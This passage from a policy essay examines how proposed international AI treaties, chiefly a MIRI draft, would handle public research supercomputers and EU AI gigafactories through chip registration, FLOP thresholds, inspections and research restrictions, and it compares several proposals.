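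Open Future also argues that building for demand that doesn't yet exist will steer European AI towards methods that need very large computers. This matters most to people who think the competition to train ever larger models is itself dangerous. The Council's amendment says that regions able to develop frontier models at scale "will lead in global innovation", and the guaranteed purchases are meant to make investors more willing to fund the sites. This effectively puts public money into that competition. It would also give governments a reason to resist a strict treaty, because they would have signed long contracts for computing that the treaty might stop them from using as planned.

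One could reasonably reply that a Europe without large computers would have less to offer in negotiations and would depend on models trained elsewhere. Seven sites with known chip counts and a public body overseeing each one would also be easier to bring into an agreement than a company's private cluster, though this depends on the contracts. EuroHPC expects the contracts to last six and a half years, and a clause letting governments restrict training under a future treaty would be much easier to add before the consortia sign than afterwards.

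### Why public funding can't define permitted use

A treaty could exempt "public research computing" from its limits. The meaning of that phrase would be fairly clear for a machine like ABCI, but it doesn't fit a gigafactory, because a private consortium owns the site, governments pay for part of it, and a foreign cloud company may control a large block of its chips.

Suppose a site divides 100,000 H100-equivalents into three partitions, or groups of chips reserved for different users. A cloud company leases 60,000 to answer questions for banks and hospitals. Start-ups rent 20,000 for small models. Governments have the other 20,000, which they give to the winner of an EU competition to train an open frontier model. An exemption for public computing would leave out the harmless work for banks and hospitals and cover only the frontier training run, which could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a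 half and 10²⁶ in five months.

An agreement would therefore have to classify the work, regardless of who owns or pays for the chips. If a partition does only one kind of work, inspectors could classify the whole partition instead of examining every job. The operator would declare how many chips the partition has, who controls them, what they do and how large a single job can get. If the partition only answers users' questions, the operator could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of servers, because answering a question usually takes a small group of chips, while training a large model requires thousands to exchange data constantly. Inspectors can check cables and switches more easily than a customer's description of its work. However, slow connections wouldn't stop a partition from generating data to train a model somewhere else.

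Partitions can also change quickly. Operators will schedule government jobs alongside commercial ones and try to assemble large blocks of chips when governments ask for them. The same chips could run inference one week and train a frontier model the next, so a partition's classification should lapse whenever its size, user or type of work changes.

Some gigafactories may cross borders. EuroHPC JU gives the example of one consortium running 75,000 chips in one country and 50,000 in another, with very fast connections between the two sites. If a training run used both sites, each government might see only part of it. The operator would have to report the whole run to both governments, and the run's total FLOP would have to count against a single limit.

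## How treaty proposals would treat research compute

The most detailed draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025, classifies computing by size and purpose, whether or not a government paid for the chips. It would put every public research supercomputer on an international register. Most projects on these machines could continue, but a team that used one of the UK's largest compute awards to train a single language model would break the agreement. By December 2026, diplomacy had produced appeals and voluntary declarations on AI, but no binding limit on training compute.

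### Declaring the machine

The draft gives most of the power to the US and China. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, where each could veto any decision, and they would appoint the head of the technical body that would run the agreement day to day. Britain, Japan and the EU countries would start as ordinary members.

Article II defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s, and its examples include "every supercomputer". Chips count together if they are in the same place, share a fast network or work on the same job. Three servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would form a covered cluster, so a university could exceed the limit without noticing when a third research group bought a server. Fewer chips would exceed it if each had more memory. ABCI's H200s are about as fast as H100s but have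 141 gigabytes each, so ten of them exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

Under Article V, each government must find these clusters within 120 days, give the technical body a register of their locations, chip types, serial numbers and network connections, and update it every 90 days. An appendix sets out a more gradual timetable, which starts with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day. Monitoring would reach those above 1,000, including Isambard-AI and ABCI, by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. The two timetables don't match, so negotiators would have to choose between them.

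Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into larger monitored facilities. These include Delta in Illinois, whose 800 older GPUs have the capacity of fewer than 200 H100s. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be onerous, since owners could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. That is true for most supercomputer users, who rarely see the machine, but the move would be harder on a university that has just built a machine room or a laboratory that needs its computer next to an instrument.

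Registration would also complicate routine maintenance. A government would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve each transfer. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Under these rules, Cambridge would have needed approval to move or scrap Dawn's 1,024 Intel GPUs when Zenith replaced it. The Executive Council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, leaving room for replacements and "modest expansion". The UK's planned twentyfold increase in public compute might not fit under such a cap.

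A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and, within that year, hand over or disable all its covered clusters. Britain would therefore lose its main research computers if it left. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be hard because if one country left to build superintelligence, others could follow.

### Which training runs need permission

| Training run | Rule in the draft | GPU-hours on H100-class chips |
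|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Under 7,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques, written permission | 7,000 to 700,000 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without a carve-out | Over 700,000 |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned without a carve-out | Over 70,000 |

The post-training limit matters a great deal for public programs because their users often start from an open model. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the general limit but twice the post-training limit.

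The draft also counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a team that used this faster arithmetic would reach the 10²⁴ limit after about 280,000 GPU-hours.

Before a run in the middle band can start, the government must send the technical body a report containing all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, with safeguards against copying. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must give written permission, and either can demand changes. During the run, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also test the finished model.

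This would be a heavy burden for small projects, since even a run on a UK Gateway award could need approval from two foreign governments. The supply of compute limits how often this could happen. The UK's 2026 open call offered 8 million GPU-hours, enough for at most about 1,100 runs of 10²² FLOP. The actual number of runs that large would be much lower, because most research runs are smaller.

Carve-outs could help more. The technical body may make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. A carve-out could allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the middle band. A standing carve-out for weather and materials models, for example, would spare many academics most of the delay. But the US or China could veto such a carve-out, so an unrelated dispute between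 them might delay research in other countries, such as British work on batteries.

Many researchers would also consider the limits far too low. The ban starts at about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. They want to monitor runs of this size anyway, partly to learn how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute, so that the technical body can adjust the limits. This is a good argument for collecting information but a weaker one for making every run wait for two signatures, since a report filed when the run starts would contain the same information.

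The limits could also change during a project, so a run that was legal when the program awarded the compute hours might become illegal before it finished. If delay posed a security risk, the technical body's director could lower the limits immediately for up to 30 days, and the Executive Council could then keep the lower limits in place.

### Keeping AI chips apart from other hardware

Article V asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, except for equipment that supports the chips. The provision is modeled on START I, the 1991 US-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, which banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites and so made both easier to monitor. Likewise, inspectors would have less unrelated activity to account for in a building that contained only AI chips.

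Research supercomputers fit this rule badly. LUMI has one section of GPUs and another of CPUs, and a scientist may need both for the same project. Isambard-AI's GH200 chips each combine a GPU and a CPU, so the two could not be separated.

Scher and colleagues write that their separation rule isn't strictly necessary, and that its inconvenience could outweigh the trouble of monitoring a mixed site. An agreement could probably drop the rule for research machines and require operators to declare both kinds of hardware.

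### Monitoring the chips

Article VII provides for continuous monitoring of every covered cluster. The technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. It could also require on-chip devices that let the Executive Council disable the chips remotely. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could check by rerunning some of the declared jobs. If the technical body still couldn't rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

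Article IV allows training runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight, but inspectors at Isambard-AI would still need records of those runs, because someone might hide a large run among them. Bristol's job records would be a reasonable starting point for the declarations.

Some of the monitoring tools suit commercial data centres better than research machines. The technical body could limit the speed of connections between chips to prevent large training runs. Climate simulations also need fast connections, so this limit would damage the science that the agreement is supposed to protect. The limit may not prevent large training runs for long either. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites Google DeepMind research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

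Limits on numerical precision look more promising. Traditional simulations mostly use 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training usually needs 16 bits or fewer. An operator could reserve part of a machine for simulation and block low-precision arithmetic there. But this wouldn't help an inspector tell an AI model for materials science from a chatbot, since both can use low precision.

Article VII allows lighter treatment for sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. A university supercomputer would probably face full monitoring and inspection, because it runs a lot of AI and holds few state secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might see different levels of monitoring as unfair. A government could also exploit the difference by moving a few defence projects onto a research computer and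 claiming lighter treatment for the whole machine. An agreement could prevent this by requiring a separate partition for the sensitive work, with its own declared number of chips.

A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection under Article X. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, compared with the seven days' notice in EuroHPC's draft contract. All of Isambard-AI could perform only about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP in 24 hours, so a government couldn't start and finish a banned training run in that time, but it could still copy a finished model elsewhere over the internet. The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the US or China could block one on its own territory.

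### Research the agreement would permit

Article VIII encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited".

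Most projects on public machines would be permitted, but the technical body could restrict some of the work these programs invite. Examples include the "novel algorithms" that the UK's open call asked for and NAIRR projects on more efficient transformers or distributed learning.

Governments would be responsible for both the programs and the researchers, and would be barred from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. UKRI could therefore cause a breach by awarding compute hours for such research, and Bristol could cause one by running the jobs. NAIRR's requirement to release results openly would conflict directly with the ban on publication.

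Scientists would have good reason to object, because applications are hard to separate from general methods. A chemist who finds a faster way to train a materials model may also have found a faster way to train a language model. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary here because better algorithms would weaken the limits on compute. As a precedent, they mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for work that combined DNA from different organisms, including bans on some especially dangerous experiments.

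Asilomar shows that scientists can accept limits on their own work, but those limits were easier to apply than limits on AI research would be. A biologist knows beforehand whether an experiment uses DNA from a dangerous pathogen, while an AI researcher often learns that a training method is much better only after trying it. The draft partly allows for this by requiring each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

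### One award used in two ways

The UK's open call offered up to 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI per project, or about 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The group might train 2,000 small models, each predicting the properties of a different family of materials. At 600 GPU-hours, each run would use about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the level that requires approval. The other 200,000 GPU-hours would go on tests and failed runs. The draft encourages research on this subject, and the group wouldn't need approval for any of the runs. Bristol would include the jobs in its declarations for the whole machine.

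The draft's definition of a training run could still catch the group, because it includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a team trains many versions of a model with different settings to find the best one. If the 2,000 models were versions of a single model, inspectors could count them as one run of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and ban it. If they also counted small searches this way, a dozen versions would be enough to require approval. Honest researchers routinely do these searches, so an agreement would need a clearer rule. It could, for example, add runs together only when one model's weights or outputs are used to train the next.

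If the group spent the whole award on one general language model, the training run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP halfway through, and none of the carve-outs named in the draft would obviously apply. The group could stay below the ban's threshold by planning a run of 650,000 GPU-hours, or 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 88 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

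The group would still need permission from both inspectors and could use only approved techniques, so a project to test a new design would probably fail. If the group started from an existing open model instead, the post-training limit would allow about 70,000 GPU-hours, a twentieth of the award.

UKRI and Bristol already collect some of the information that the draft requires:

| Requirement | Existing paperwork | What would be new |
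|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Bristol's records of its own hardware | Serial numbers and connections reported abroad every 90 days |
| Estimate of FLOP | GPU-hours requested in the application | An estimate for each large run, with the model's size |
| Code and data | Project description; Bristol can ask about software and data | Complete code and supervised access to all the data |
| Approved techniques | Description of the method | A check against an international list |
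| Permission to start | Peer review and an award from UKRI | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Evidence of the work done | Job and accounting records | Declared workloads, independent sensors and repeat runs |
| Type of research | Stated purpose and subject area | A ruling on whether the work is restricted |

The application would be most useful for noticing when a group switches to different work from what it proposed. Someone who compared Bristol's records with the proposal would notice if a group had promised 2,000 small models but kept 160 chips working together for months. The new requirements would matter more if the group had planned the deception or the government was helping it.

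### How other proposals would treat the same work

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits as the MIRI draft but distributes power more widely. An international agency would review runs in the middle band, instead of American and Chinese inspectors. A run could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend that deadline as often as it liked. Ten of its council's 15 members could approve an exception, so no single country could block one for materials science.

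A group planning a language model would do better under the conditional treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Developers could continue a large training run as long as national AI safety institutes were convinced that the risk was acceptable. The AI Security Institute would presumably test a British university's model during training. Other countries might doubt the result, because the institute belongs to the government that awarded the compute hours.

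Scholefield and colleagues leave the compute threshold for regulating runs to the safety institutes. The thresholds in the proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues differ by a factor of ten thousand. The lowest would regulate runs above 10²¹ FLOP, or about 700 GPU-hours, which would include many of the runs on a modest award. The highest is 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the compute in the whole UK award.

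Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a global "pause button" relies partly on vetting. Large computing providers would verify customers' identities, record each project's purpose and log its use. Automated systems would raise an alarm if a project used more hours than it had declared. UKRI and Bristol already do much of this vetting. However, the alarm would not detect the switch in the example, because both versions use 1.4 million GPU-hours.

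Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss secure processors that would create a digital receipt for each step of a computation. Inspectors could add up the receipts behind a finished model to find its total FLOP, which would expose a large run split among several awards. The hardware doesn't exist yet and would take several years to develop. A licence that stops a chip after an agreed number of operations is a cruder option, but it could arrive sooner through software updates. It would work much like an award that runs out, except that an outside authority would control renewal.

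Harack and colleagues study how to check compliance with such rules. They assume that developers will learn to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to monitor small sites as well as large ones. If so, exempting modest university clusters would be risky. The checks could still be less intrusive than resident inspectors. Simple devices in each data centre would collect evidence, and a facility that all sides had verified would analyse it without revealing secrets.

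| Proposal | Where limits start | Who decides | Room for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Permission at 10²² FLOP, ban at 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors | Carve-outs, which either country can veto |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Same limits | International agency | Carve-outs by two-thirds vote |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Set by safety institutes | National safety institutes | No exemption, but safe runs may continue |
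| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP as an example | Regulators, with vetting by providers | No separate class |

None of these four proposals registers research facilities as a separate class or names public compute programs as a permitted use. Some of the plans that Scholefield and colleagues review come closest, since they would let a joint international laboratory do training forbidden to everyone else. One would reserve all training runs above 10²³ FLOP for that laboratory, and another would reserve all those above 10²⁴ FLOP. These exemptions cover the largest runs, while a permitted-use tier would mainly protect small ones. Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption even for an international institute, and would apply the same rules to public and private developers.

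### What to register, and with whom

An agreement that did create a research tier would have to decide whether to register facilities, projects or training runs.

A register of facilities would be short and fairly stable. The UK would list two machines for AIRR, with their chips and operators. Other countries could calculate the most training each machine could do, but they could not tell from the register what it was being used for. A government could therefore hide a forbidden training run by labeling the site a "research facility".

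A register of projects would also record each award's purpose and the person responsible for it. The programs already keep lists of projects, although these lists are long. A project is also the wrong unit for a FLOP limit, because one award can cover 2,000 small models or a single large one.

The proposed treaties restrict training runs, so a register of runs would be the most useful for enforcement. It would also be the most work to maintain if it included every experiment. Registering only runs above a minimum size would keep it manageable, as long as operators could show that smaller jobs weren't parts of a larger run.

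A sensible agreement would combine an international register of facilities and large runs with national lists of projects that inspectors can consult when a run looks suspicious. Registration shouldn't exempt a machine from any rules. It should only speed up approval when the declared work is small or clearly limited to one application, and the operator's records support the declaration.

Choosing a registrar involves a trade-off between confidentiality and trust. A national registrar would understand the local programs and could protect unpublished research, but foreign governments would have little reason to believe its reports about its own country. The MIRI draft would require the technical body to pass everything it received to the US and China unfiltered. Both could then check the evidence themselves, but British researchers' unpublished work might reach their strongest competitors.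 In the companion draft, the agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. That would suit scientists better, but suspicious governments would have to trust the agency's judgement.

National registrars could hold the detailed files and send the international body only the chip counts, run sizes and dates. Inspectors would still need the right to examine the original records on site, including some chosen at random, because a government could otherwise report false figures that were consistent with each other.

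States could also share a research computer. Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources, because the members of a joint institution can see how it uses what they contribute. Each member would have its own staff and records at the site, so none would have to rely entirely on what the host reported. But members still couldn't see what the others did on their other computers, and export controls could keep rivals' researchers out.

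Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their agreement in which the US and China first exchange limited information about chips, then disclose data-centre locations and give notice of large training runs. Public research machines would be easy to start with, since governments already publish where most of them are and how many chips they contain. Officials could use them to test the forms, FLOP calculations and inspection methods before asking companies and defence ministries to accept the same rules.
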